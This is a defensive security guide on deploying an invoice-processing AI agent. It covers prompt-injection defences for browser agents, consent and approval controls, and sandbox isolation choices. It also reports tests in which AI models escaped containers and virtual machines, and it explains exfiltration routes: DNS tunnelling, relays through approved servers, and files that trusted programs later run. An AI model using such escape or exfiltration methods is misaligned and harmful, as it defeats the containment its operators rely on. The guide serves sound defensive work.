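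### Two defences that restrict what page text can do

Some researchers now assume that an agent will sometimes be misled by hostile text, and try to limit what it can do afterwards. Prismata, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, sits between the agent and the browser and controls which parts of a page the agent may see and which buttons it may use for the task (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

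Making this decision requires reading the page, so the same text could also mislead the model that makes it. Prismata therefore shows a separate language model only one button or link at a time, along with the page sections that contain it. When the model judges the "Account settings" button, for example, it doesn't see the customer reviews further down, so a hostile review can't influence the result. Prismata also works inwards from the outermost section. If it finds a section with a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything inside as untrusted before reading any of it. Ordinary code then removes forbidden items from the agent's view and rejects any attempt to use them.

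This works only if the separate model rarely has to read text written by outsiders. Villa and colleagues checked 90,408 pieces of such text on real pages and found that 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, a heading or similar clue came first.

In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent was weak even without Prismata, so this drop is little guide to how much a better agent's performance would fall. Prismata works only on text, whereas many browser agents use screenshots.

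Iqbal objects that Prismata still relies on a language model to guess who wrote each part of a page. Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead records which script created or changed each element as the page loads. The browser doesn't keep this record, and on 1,270 real pages it attributed 58.7% of the elements that came from outsiders to the site itself.

INTACT also shows the agent's model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence a decision about the checkout button. Code then limits each action to what the element can normally do, and requires the user's approval before the agent acts on an element supplied by an outsider. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 73.1% of the attacks got through the planning stage of an ordinary agent, compared with 12.8% for INTACT, and these could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

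Both systems protect people on honest websites, so neither would protect the invoice agent from a supplier that had built a hostile portal. INTACT also trusts whatever a site's servers deliver. In webmail, that would probably include the text of a stranger's email, although the text couldn't direct a click elsewhere on the page. Neither system can help when the attack stays within the task, such as a false account number on an invoice the agent has to read.

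### What each control stops and what it costs

The invoice company can't buy Prismata or INTACT as part of its extension, but it has six more ordinary controls to choose from.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost to the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site allowlist | Visits to attackers' sites and to consent pages not on the list | Hostile text on a permitted portal or in the inbox | Upkeep for up to 60 portals, and some broken sign-ins |
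| Separate account | Access to the clerk's other mail, and any action the account has no right to take | Misuse of the rights it does have | Extra logins, which some suppliers may refuse |
| Read-only mode | Sending, approving and changing records | False figures in what the agent reports | The clerk fills in forms and sends replies |
| Human confirmation | Harmful actions that the clerk notices | Requests approved by habit, or by the agent | The clerk's time and attention |
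| Content classifier | Many known kinds of hostile text | New wording, and scams that contain no instruction | False alarms and some delay |
| Confining information to its site | Private data typed into another site | Harmful actions within one site | A question for each legitimate transfer |

An allowlist has to name exact hosts. Hossen's agents could visit only the sites in the test, but the attack still worked because the consent page was one of them. If the webmail provider's consent page has its own host name, the company can leave that host off the list and have the clerk sign in before the agent starts.

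The software or the account has to enforce read-only mode. Asking the agent to read and summarise isn't enough, since Hossen's agents were given that request and still approved access. The company should also ask whether the agent can open any link in this mode, because a web address can carry private data to the site it points to.

Content classifiers are worth having as an extra layer of defense. Anthropic runs one kind on incoming text and, in some products, another on the agent's actions, so an attack there has to get past both. In the coding test, the classifiers on incoming text cut successful attempts by about two thirds, but at least one attack still succeeded in four of the 40 scenarios.

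Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to implement the last control in the table. It labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and the labels stay attached when the agent summarises or rewrites the information. If the agent tries to type labelled information into another site, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. It eliminated leaks in their benchmark and made the agent 2% to 6% slower, not counting the time people spend responding to the prompts.

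The company should begin with the separate account and the allowlist, because no text on a page can change either. The account should be able to read the invoice mailbox and download from the portals, but not approve apps or change settings. If the agent must also answer suppliers, the company can restrict it to replies with fixed wording.

### How confirmation fails

The remaining risk is usually left to a person who clicks "Allow". If the invoice agent asks once per invoice, the clerk answers about 19 requests each working day, or 4,800 a year. If two of those are hostile, they will look the same as the thousands of harmless ones. By then the clerk will reasonably have learned to say yes, and asking more often would strengthen that habit.

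The attacker can also supply what the clerk reads before deciding. In Hossen's experiment, the service blocked every forbidden approval, but in 49 of 53 consent runs the agent's final report listed approving the access review as a next step for the user. The attacker's request then appears to the clerk as advice from the company's own assistant, and a clerk who follows it gives the approval that the service blocked the agent from giving.

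A better approval prompt appears only for rare, serious actions and takes its details from the system that will carry them out. For a payment, it would show the payee and account number from the accounting system beside the account number already on file, and mark any difference. The agent's explanation can appear below, labelled as the agent's. The company can check whether clerks read the prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with a wrong account number and counting how many clerks approve it.

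None of this helps if the agent can click the approval button. Consent pages treat a signed-in session as evidence that a person is present, but an agent in the same browser can use that session too. As with Dispatch, approvals therefore belong on a separate device or under an account that the agent can't use. Requiring a fresh login before an approval should also stop the agent, unless the browser has saved the password.

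### Blocking agentic browsers or allowing them under limits

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block agentic browsers for the time being. The case for blocking is strongest for ordinary employees' browsers, which hold logins for email, payroll and many other services. A company can't know in advance which pages every employee's agent will read, and no vendor can promise that the agent will ignore hostile text. OpenAI, which sells the Atlas browser, conceded the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A company loses little by waiting if its staff use the agent mainly for convenience.

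The case for allowing these agents under limits also assumes that they will always be vulnerable to manipulation. A company should therefore judge them by what they could do if manipulated, which depends on their accounts and permissions. Hossen's result supports this view, since a simple check stopped every attack even though the agents remained as easy to manipulate as before. A ban also has gaps, because employees may use an agent on a personal account or a home computer, where the company cannot control it.

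Since Gartner's advice, Anthropic's results for browser use have improved, which weakens the argument that the models are too easy to fool. But the high leak rates for Comet and Atlas come from June 2026, so the problem persisted in products that people were using. Blocking has also become more complicated because Chrome and Edge are adding their own agents. Companies now have to find and switch off features in browsers they already use, not just forbid a few unfamiliar ones.

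Blocking agents is the better default for employees' everyday browsers, because the limits that would make an agent safe there mostly don't exist. A company can reasonably allow an agent for a narrow task if it can name the sites, the account and the permitted actions, and can show that something other than the model enforces those limits. The invoice company could reasonably switch off agents in the clerk's normal profile and allow one in a separate profile, with its own account that can't approve anything. If the company can't get that account, it should have the clerk download the invoices and give the agent only the files.

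## Judging how well a sandbox isolates code from its host

The agent opens the invoices in the sandbox, whether it or the clerk downloaded them. Outsiders made those files, and nobody has reviewed the code the agent writes to read them. The reviewer therefore has to work out what hostile code in the sandbox could reach if it tried to get out.

How well a sandbox isolates code from its host depends mainly on the kernel and the hypervisor. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program must send it a request, called a system call, to open a file or use the network. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

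### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The more a sandbox shares with its host, the more places there are where a flaw could let code escape. The table is ordered roughly from weakest isolation to strongest.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What a flaw could give away | Cost in speed and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside a programming language or WebAssembly | The process that runs the code, and everything beneath it | Whatever that process can reach | Very fast and cheap, but many libraries don't work |
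| Container | The host's kernel | The host and every other container on it | Starts in about 90 milliseconds and runs most Linux software |
| Container with an intercepting kernel, such as gVisor | A smaller part of the host's kernel | The substitute kernel, then possibly the host | Slower system calls, and some software fails |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hypervisor and a few virtual devices | The host and its other virtual machines | Starts in about 150 milliseconds, uses more memory and supports few devices |
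| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and many virtual devices | The host and its other virtual machines | Slower to start, but runs almost anything |
| Separate hardware or cloud account | The network, and any logins in common | Whatever that network and those logins reach | The most money and administration |

The two start times come from *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), which compares 14 sandbox products. They are for one product of each kind, Daytona and E2B, so other products will differ.

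A full virtual machine does not always isolate code better than a small one, despite its place in the table. It emulates more hardware, such as displays and network cards, and each emulated device adds code that might contain a flaw.

### Terrarium and limits inside a language

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a restricted area of memory. The AI company Cohere used it in Terrarium, a sandbox for Python code written by language models. According to SourcePulse's *cohere-terrarium*, Terrarium was quick and cheap to host, and kept its files only in memory. The Python code ran inside a larger JavaScript program.

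The CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes how code could escape the Terrarium sandbox (CVE-2026-5752). Terrarium's JavaScript gave the Python code an object that still had a link back to the surrounding program. Hostile code could follow this link and run any command as the administrator of the container around Terrarium, which left the container as the only barrier between the code and the host. The code could then read passwords stored in the container and contact databases on the same network.

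The CERT Coordination Center notified Cohere on 19 February 2026 and published the flaw on 21 April. Version 1.0.1 fixes it, but Cohere has archived the project and will release no further patches. The flaw's official record, as shown in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)*, lists 1.0.1 as affected, so a scanner that relies on the record may flag the repaired version.

A reviewer who finds Terrarium in a product should ask when the vendor will replace it, even if it is version 1.0.1. Cohere has abandoned the code and will not fix newly found flaws. Jeremy Brown found this one with the help of AI, and others can search for more in the same way.

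### Containers and the shared kernel

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux flaw made public in spring 2026, shows the danger of sharing a kernel. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* explains that the flaw dates from 2017 and let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, even with read-only permission. Containers on one machine often share such copies.

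Red Hat (2026) tried the Copy Fail exploit on an ordinary container with extra restrictions on its files, system calls and network. The exploit worked, and the file it altered appeared in a new container on the same machine. The exploit failed when Red Hat ran the container inside a small virtual machine. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, but it published its test files, so others can repeat the experiment. In a separate test, the virtual machine did not stop code from sending data out over the network, since that depends on network settings.

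Two sandbox vendors' accounts fit this result. Daytona (2026), which uses containers, acknowledged that code in one sandbox could have altered cached files visible to other customers on the same machine, although it saw no escape to the host. E2B reported that its customers were safe from one another because each sandbox has its own kernel in a Firecracker virtual machine. Daytona's account is more convincing because the company had nothing to gain from the admission.

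A container's settings can still make a large difference. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a lab test of the container set-up that GNOME, a Linux desktop project, uses to build its software. These containers run without administrator rights on the host, and the kernel blocked the exploit's attempt to gain them. This is consistent with Red Hat's result, because Red Hat's exploit altered a shared file, which didn't require administrator rights.

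### How well AI models escape from containers

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a container (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). Each of its 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted, either a careless setting or a flaw in the kernel or the container software. The model had to read a file outside its container. The whole test ran inside a virtual machine to keep any escape from doing harm.

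In the first results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. Both models succeeded 40% of the time at the third of five difficulty levels and never at the two hardest. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Mythos Preview had 40 times their token budget, so the improvement was not all due to a better model.

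Every container in the benchmark had a security hole, so the results don't show how often a model would escape from a container without one. But holes are easy to leave by accident. The models found four escape routes the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default.

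Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) has more encouraging results for containers. The security company Escape gave four Claude models a shell in eleven containers, nine with a bad setting and two it had hardened. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the eight easiest containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. No model escaped from either hardened container, one of which was an ordinary container while the other ran gVisor.

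Escape ran the tests, wrote the article and sponsored its publication, so a reviewer who wants to rely on the result should ask Escape for the full study. The tests were also small, with 63 runs across eleven containers (about six each) and a budget of $2 per attempt. When the stronger models couldn't get out of a container, they tried between 7 and 22 things before stopping. This is good evidence that hardening defeats a cheap, short attempt, but it doesn't show what a model could do if it ran overnight.

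Sysdig, another security company, observed a real attack in which an AI agent broke out of a container to the host. The container had access to the service that controls all the containers on its machine, a bad setting that also appears in both sets of tests. The agent also tried Copy Fail.

### Adding an intercepting kernel

gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The substitute handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the real kernel. Cohen and Fogel point out that security then depends on gVisor's own code being correct. That code has had flaws, and releasealert.dev lists one, rated 7.8 out of 10, that let users without special rights open restricted files.

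Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that its hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself. A reviewer should therefore ask which parts of a sandbox the vendor wrote, because outsiders have tested those parts the least.

The main drawback of gVisor is that some programs behave differently or fail. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers, followed by fixes for the differences. Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, so the problem is manageable for a company with engineers available to work on it. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, notes that gVisor can't run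 containers inside its containers, but an invoice parser doesn't need to do that.

### The virtual machine that a model left

In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work. A researcher at the firm told the model to escape a full virtual machine and read a file on the host, which ran Debian 12, an older but still supported version of Linux. The virtual machine used KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, and QEMU, a program that imitates the rest of the hardware. After each success, the researcher updated the host and let the model try again.

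| State of the host | Flaws the model used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel without a recent fix | Januscape, a KVM flaw that had been public for a few weeks | The host froze |
| All Debian 12 updates installed | Two flaws in a networking library, both fixed by its developers but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source code | Three previously unknown flaws, and a KVM flaw whose fix had not reached Debian 12 | Escape |

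Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes, although the first was a crash. The researcher had no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more work. No exploit was public, so the model had already written its own. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery of Januscape, which gives an idea of how much such a flaw is worth (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026).

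Some details of the set-up helped the model. It started outside the virtual machine and logged in, which could have made cheating easier, although the researcher could check the finished exploits for that. The host's protections against processor flaws were off, but the model found attacks on those flaws too unreliable and did not use them. It also had about 12 hours, and nobody was trying to stop it. A current kernel would have blocked one step in the last chain of flaws, though the model might have found another.

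The same model did worse against Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed with few features to leave less to attack. The model froze the host machine by using kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Freezing the host would have stopped the work of every other customer on it. Trail of Bits considers Firecracker a much harder target and says more time might have changed the result.

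Firecracker relies on KVM, and a companion program called the jailer confines each virtual machine as a second barrier. Firecracker and the jailer have both had flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a jailer flaw, published in January, that could overwrite files on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker flaw from April that let an administrator inside the virtual machine crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host.

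Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that no escapes occurred when Edera ran the SandboxEscapeBench scenarios against its own product, which avoids the shared kernel. This is weaker evidence than the Firecracker test, both because Edera sells the product and because the scenarios use known weaknesses in containers, so they were likely to fail against a different design.

A virtual machine on an employee's computer carries an extra risk because the host holds that person's files and logins. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had got Claude Cowork out of its Linux virtual machine and into the Mac hosting it. They used a Linux flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in mid-June. The researchers' advice to restrict folder access suggests that the folders shared with the Mac were part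 of the problem. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default.

A virtual machine can also hide an attack from security teams. Anthropic found that customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The company now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Separate hardware and separate accounts

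Running a sandbox on separate hardware leaves nothing useful within reach if code escapes. If the invoice sandbox has its own computer, with no stored passwords and no route to the accounting system, an escape gives the attacker access to an otherwise empty computer and the invoices already in the sandbox.

A separate cloud account is cheaper, but it usually separates only permissions. Its virtual machines may still share physical computers with other customers' machines unless the company pays for dedicated hardware. The separate account stops an attacker from using the company's main cloud permissions, as long as no login works in both accounts.

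### Why a fix can take months to arrive

Patch delay is the time between a developer's fix and its installation on the machine that needs it. A kernel fix usually goes from the kernel's developers to a Linux distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, then to the sandbox vendor's hosts, and it can be delayed at any step.

In the Trail of Bits test, the researcher had not yet installed the fix for Januscape, a common delay. Installing every Debian update then did not fix the two library flaws, because Debian 12 still shipped an old version of the library. One of the library fixes had no CVE number, and the developers had not labelled the later KVM fix as a security fix. A vendor that installs every security update the day it appears would therefore still have been vulnerable.

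The Copy Fail exploit was public before many distributions had a fix. When Docker published its advice, Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had patched kernels but Ubuntu didn't. Docker's update protected containers on hosts without a patched kernel, so a vendor didn't have to wait for its distribution to patch the kernel.

Capable models make patch delay more dangerous. Writing an exploit from a published fix used to take an expert, which gave defenders some time. GPT-5.6-Cyber produced an exploit for Januscape in about an hour, though the exploit was unreliable. AI also helps people find old flaws. According to Escape's article, Tencent used its own AI system to find a nine-year-old Linux flaw. In one set-up, the flaw let a virtual machine write into the QEMU process on its host.

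### Matching the isolation to the threat

The right level depends on what the code in the sandbox might try to do.

| Threat | Example | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Careless code | The agent's script deletes the wrong folder or fills the memory | A hardened container with limits on memory, time and files |
| Hostile code from an outsider | A crafted PDF takes over the program that reads it and tries a published exploit | A small virtual machine for each task, or gVisor if the vendor patches quickly |
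| A model able to find new flaws | The agent searches for hours for a way out, because of hostile text or to finish its task | A small virtual machine on hardware that holds nothing else, with short time limits and live monitoring |

Carelessly written code isn't designed to exploit kernel flaws, so the sandbox's settings matter more than its type of isolation. A container without administrator rights, access to the host's folders or control over other containers will stop most accidents.

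Hostile code from an outsider is different because the attacker can arrive with an exploit they have already tested. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. gVisor is a defensible exception, given its record at Anthropic and in Escape's test, but that test didn't involve an attacker with a new kernel exploit.

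Every isolation type has had failures against the third threat. The reviewer should assume that an escape is possible, then reduce the time available for an escape and the value of what escaped code could reach. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run, starting each run in a fresh environment and watching for unusual activity. Crashes deserve particular attention, because a vendor that restarts a crashed sandbox without investigating the cause may be giving an attacker another try. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts in SandboxEscapeBench ended with the sandbox unresponsive, and the Trail of Bits host also froze repeatedly.

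The last two threats can overlap. If a hidden line in an invoice steers the agent, an attacker who couldn't write a kernel exploit might get the agent's own model to write one. The reviewer should therefore choose isolation strong enough to contain the most capable model that will use the sandbox.

### What to ask the sandbox vendor

The word "sandbox" covers every row of the first table, so the reviewer needs specific answers.

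- Isolation type. The vendor should name the technology and version for the exact plan on offer, and say who maintains it. It should also say whether some jobs run with weaker isolation, for example when a program doesn't work in gVisor.
- Sharing between customers. The reviewer should ask whether another customer's code ever runs on the same kernel, and whether it runs on the same physical machine. The first is a reason to refuse a tool that handles payments.
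- Patch delay. A promise to patch promptly is hard to check. It is better to ask on which dates the vendor's last host received protection against Copy Fail and Januscape, and how the vendor finds fixes that nobody has labelled as security fixes.
- Lifetime of each environment. Cohen and Fogel list products whose sessions last up to 24 hours and others that persist. A fresh environment for each task removes anything hostile that the last one left behind. Saved copies need a separate question because, as Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Blink and it's back*, explain, restoring a gVisor sandbox brings back every process and the contents of its memory. A copy saved after the sandbox opened a hostile invoice would bring the hostile code back too.
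- Outside test reports. A useful report names the version tested, the model or people who attacked it, and their time and budget. It should also say whether they looked for new flaws or only tried known ones. "No escapes" after $2 attempts is a much weaker result than the same words after a week.

CoSAI adds a check that the company can run itself. Before each run, a short program confirms that the sandbox blocks what it should, such as a network connection or access to a file outside its folder. This catches a setting that someone changed by mistake, but not an unknown flaw.

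### The choice for the invoice agent

The invoice company should use a small virtual machine for each invoice, with a container inside it, and delete both once the agent has its figures. The host should be in a cloud account that holds nothing else. The sandbox shouldn't run on the clerk's computer or the RPA control server, because code that escaped could reach the logins stored there.

This sandbox needs stronger isolation than an ordinary container provides, because it opens outsiders' files and the robot pays the amounts it outputs. An ordinary container would be enough if the only danger were the agent's own mistakes. But if another customer's code could alter the files the sandbox uses, as Copy Fail allowed, it might change an amount without touching the accounting system.

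The added delay is negligible. Each virtual machine takes about 150 milliseconds to start, so starting 400 adds one minute of waiting per month. The parser needs no display, sound or network connection, so the company loses nothing by using a virtual machine without them. The company can also stop any job that runs for more than two minutes. That is more than enough time to read an invoice and far less than the hours GPT-5.6-Cyber needed.

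A dedicated physical machine would be safer still, but it is hard to justify for a sandbox that holds one invoice at a time and no passwords. The company should reconsider if it later puts credentials in the sandbox or lets the agent work there for hours.

If the vendor offers only gVisor, the company can still accept it on three conditions: no other customer's code runs on the same host, each invoice gets a new environment, and the vendor can show that it protected its hosts against Copy Fail within days. If the vendor offers only ordinary containers on machines that customers share, the reviewer should refuse it for this agent.

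## Controlling the sandbox's network, files and secrets

Even when a sandbox isolates code from its host, the code can leak data through a route that the settings permit, or write a file that a program outside later trusts. Neither requires a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor, so a stronger virtual machine doesn't help.

Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a program with open internet access does not need to escape the sandbox, because it can send whatever it can read to an outside server. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells a sandbox. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) supports the argument with a test in which a small virtual machine alone did not stop data from leaving.

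In the invoice company's design, each virtual machine holds a single invoice, and an attacker who sent that invoice gains nothing by stealing it. The danger comes from anything else the code can reach, such as other suppliers' invoices, the company's cloud storage or a password. An open route out of the sandbox also lets an attacker send new instructions to code that is already running. The reviewer therefore has to check what data the code can reach and the sandbox's egress, meaning every route by which data can leave.

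### Name lookups as a way out

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address that computers use. A computer sends the name to a nearby DNS server, which forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can therefore see which names people look up under it.

Hostile code can send out stolen data by looking up a made-up name under the attacker's domain, with the data as the first part of the name. The attacker's server receives this as an ordinary DNS query, and its reply can carry instructions back. Each part of a name holds up to 63 characters, so one lookup is enough for a bank account number.

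AWS left DNS lookups on in the code interpreter of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The interpreter runs code that an agent writes, and customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has full internet access. VPC mode puts the code in a private network whose rules the customer sets. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

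The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that this description was wrong. In its first test, code in Sandbox mode tried to contact an outside server and the command seemed to fail, but the DNS lookup still reached the researchers. BeyondTrust then built a two-way channel out of lookups and their answers. To demonstrate the attack, it planted instructions in a spreadsheet for the agent's model to turn into code. The researchers could then send commands through the channel and read sample customer records, keys and revenue figures from cloud storage, without having to break out of the Firecracker virtual machine around the code.

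The code could open that storage because of its role, the set of permissions AWS attaches to it. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit let code read all of a customer's files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and every password in its Secrets Manager, and gave it full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases. With a role limited to one storage folder, the same open DNS lookups would have leaked far less. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42 also got data out through DNS and found exposed credentials.

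AWS changed its response several times. BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, then decided in December to correct the documentation instead. It said publicly that the behaviour was expected, that DNS was on so that code could reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

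Code has to look up S3's address before using it, as AWS said, but that only justifies lookups of S3's own names. The April change suggests that AWS could block the rest after all. Reviewers may still come across AWS's earlier refusal, because BeyondTrust's page announces the fix at the top but still gives the refusal in its list of common questions. A test lookup from the company's own account will show whether the fix applies there.

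*Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* (Fisher, 2026) recommends that companies that need some lookups use a short list of permitted domains, plus alerts for frequent or random-looking lookups. The list is the better control because alerts may catch somebody copying a database but are likely to miss a single account number.

Network settings can also be more open than they look. According to Vercel's guide *Sandbox firewall*, new sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default. Even if a customer limits a sandbox to certain IP addresses, such as those of the customer's own private network, code can still look up any domain name, and so send data out through DNS, unless the customer also lists permitted domains. The strictest setting, deny-all, blocks DNS lookups too.

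### Approved servers that pass data on

A company that can't block a sandbox's network access entirely usually allows access to a few named sites. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR showed how code in Vercel Sandbox could get data past such an allowlist.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR's researchers designed a digital certificate, a file computers exchange to prove their identity, to get data out of a sandbox. When the sandboxed code sent the certificate to an approved server, that server contacted a second server, controlled by the attacker, in a request that carried the data. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its firewall did not block the traffic.

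When Smalley's article appeared on 13 October, Vercel had no patch. It had told AIR that it needed time to develop one, and had not answered Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no real attacks but couldn't rule them out. A buyer in December should ask Vercel whether a fix exists. Even without one, deny-all should prevent this particular attack, because it leaves no approved server to receive the certificate.

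Vercel had invited people to attack the same firewall two months earlier. According to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), Vercel offered up to $50,000 per flaw from 18 August to 1 September, for escapes from the virtual machine and ways past the firewall. AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that the certificate flaw appeared to be longstanding, so it was probably there during the contest. A reviewer can count such a contest in a vendor's favour, but it doesn't prove that the firewall works.

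Allowlists also fail when two programs read different site names for the same request. Vercel's firewall normally reads only the site name at the start of an encrypted connection. Where many sites share the same servers, code may be able to give an approved name there and a different one inside the encrypted request. Many hosting providers refuse such requests, and a customer can set the firewall to decrypt the request and correct the name.

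Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a related flaw. Its filter checked whether a site name had an approved ending, but a specially written name could pass the check and lead somewhere else. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* lists versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 as affected and 2.1.90 as fixed.

### Approved sites that accept uploads

An attacker can send stolen data out without exploiting a flaw if an approved site accepts uploads, as a code-hosting site, a shared drive or a web form does. The firewall's log will show a normal connection to a permitted site.

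Lasso Security demonstrated this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox called OpenShell. OpenShell's default rules let two programs connect to GitHub. The researchers' script used those programs and a GitHub login hidden in the script to submit the agent's configuration file to a project that stood in for an attacker's. The script could have sent any other file the agent could read. A rule that allows all of GitHub could not have prevented this, because the attacker's projects are on the same site as the company's.

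Rules about individual requests are more precise. Vercel's firewall can treat requests differently by path and method, so a customer could let code read from an address without letting it write there. The customer has to end the list of rules with one that rejects everything else, because a request that matches no rule still goes through to the approved site. Code that is only allowed to read can still send out a little data in the address it requests.

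An approved server can also have flaws. In July and August 2026, AI laboratories' models reached outside systems from misconfigured test environments. GitLab (2026) explains that OpenAI's model got out through a software package server, which was on the allowlist and had the internet connection that the sandbox lacked. Before adding a server to the allowlist, a reviewer should find out what it can reach and what the sandbox might send to it.

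The invoice sandbox can avoid these problems by permitting no sites. It needs software libraries that read PDFs, but the company can install them once, save a copy of the sandbox, and start every run from that copy. Tuttle suggests opening the network for set-up and closing it before untrusted code runs. That suits tasks whose needs vary, but it adds a step that can go wrong. For this agent, it is safer to create each sandbox with deny-all already on.

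### Files that a program outside trusts

Even when the network is closed, the files that a sandbox produces can be a risk. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security described seven flaws in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent hardly ever had to break the sandbox directly, because it could write something that a trusted program outside would later run or load.

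A coding agent has permission to change files in a project folder. The developer's editor reads the same folder, and some of the files there contain commands that the editor runs automatically. If the agent changes one of those files, the editor may run the new command with the developer's full rights.

Cohen and colleagues sort the flaws into four classes:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Products | Fix |
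|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox built on a list of forbidden actions | The agent can do anything the designers forgot to forbid | Antigravity | Ask Google |
| Project settings that work as code | A program outside runs commands from files the agent can change | Cursor (three flaws) and Antigravity (one) | All three fixed in Cursor, two of them in version 3.0.0; ask Google about Antigravity |
| Commands approved by name | A command that normally only reads files can do more with certain options | Codex CLI | Version 0.95.0 |
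| A powerful service outside the sandbox | The agent gets a background service, here Docker's, to do what the sandbox forbids | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Pillar sells software that monitors for this kind of handover, so it benefits from concern about the problem. But the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws and Google accepted the other two as valid, which is good evidence that the findings are real. The problem also extends beyond these products' mistakes. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that another company, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in the year.

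Google rated its two flaws less severe because an attacker would first have to trick a developer or get them to trust a malicious project. That is reasonable for a developer who opens only familiar projects, but less reassuring for an agent like the invoice company's, which has to open files from outsiders.

The invoice sandbox doesn't share a folder with anyone's computer, but other programs still use its output. Suppose it returns a spreadsheet, and an attacker has put a formula where the invoice number should be. When the clerk opens the file, the spreadsheet program may run the formula.

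The company should therefore have the sandbox return only the few fixed fields that ordinary code compares with the purchase order, and no files. That code should also reject an invoice number in the wrong format, an amount that isn't a number, and any extra data.

If a sandbox shares a folder with a person's computer, Cohen and colleagues recommend asking what the agent can write there and which outside programs trust those files. The vendor should also be able to show what the product records when one of those programs runs something the agent wrote.

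### Three ways to supply a key

Some sandboxed code has to log in to another service with a key, a kind of password for programs. The three usual ways of supplying the key differ in what hostile code can do with it.

| Method | What hostile code can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Put the key in the sandbox | Copy it and use it from anywhere | The key's permissions, until somebody cancels it |
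| Issue a short-lived key | Copy it and use it until it expires | The key's permissions and its expiry time |
| Have an outside proxy add the key | Make approved requests while the sandbox runs | The key's permissions and the proxy's rules |

Every program in the sandbox, including a malicious package, can read a key stored in a file or setting there. Tuttle points out that a thief can keep using a copy of the key long after the sandbox has stopped.

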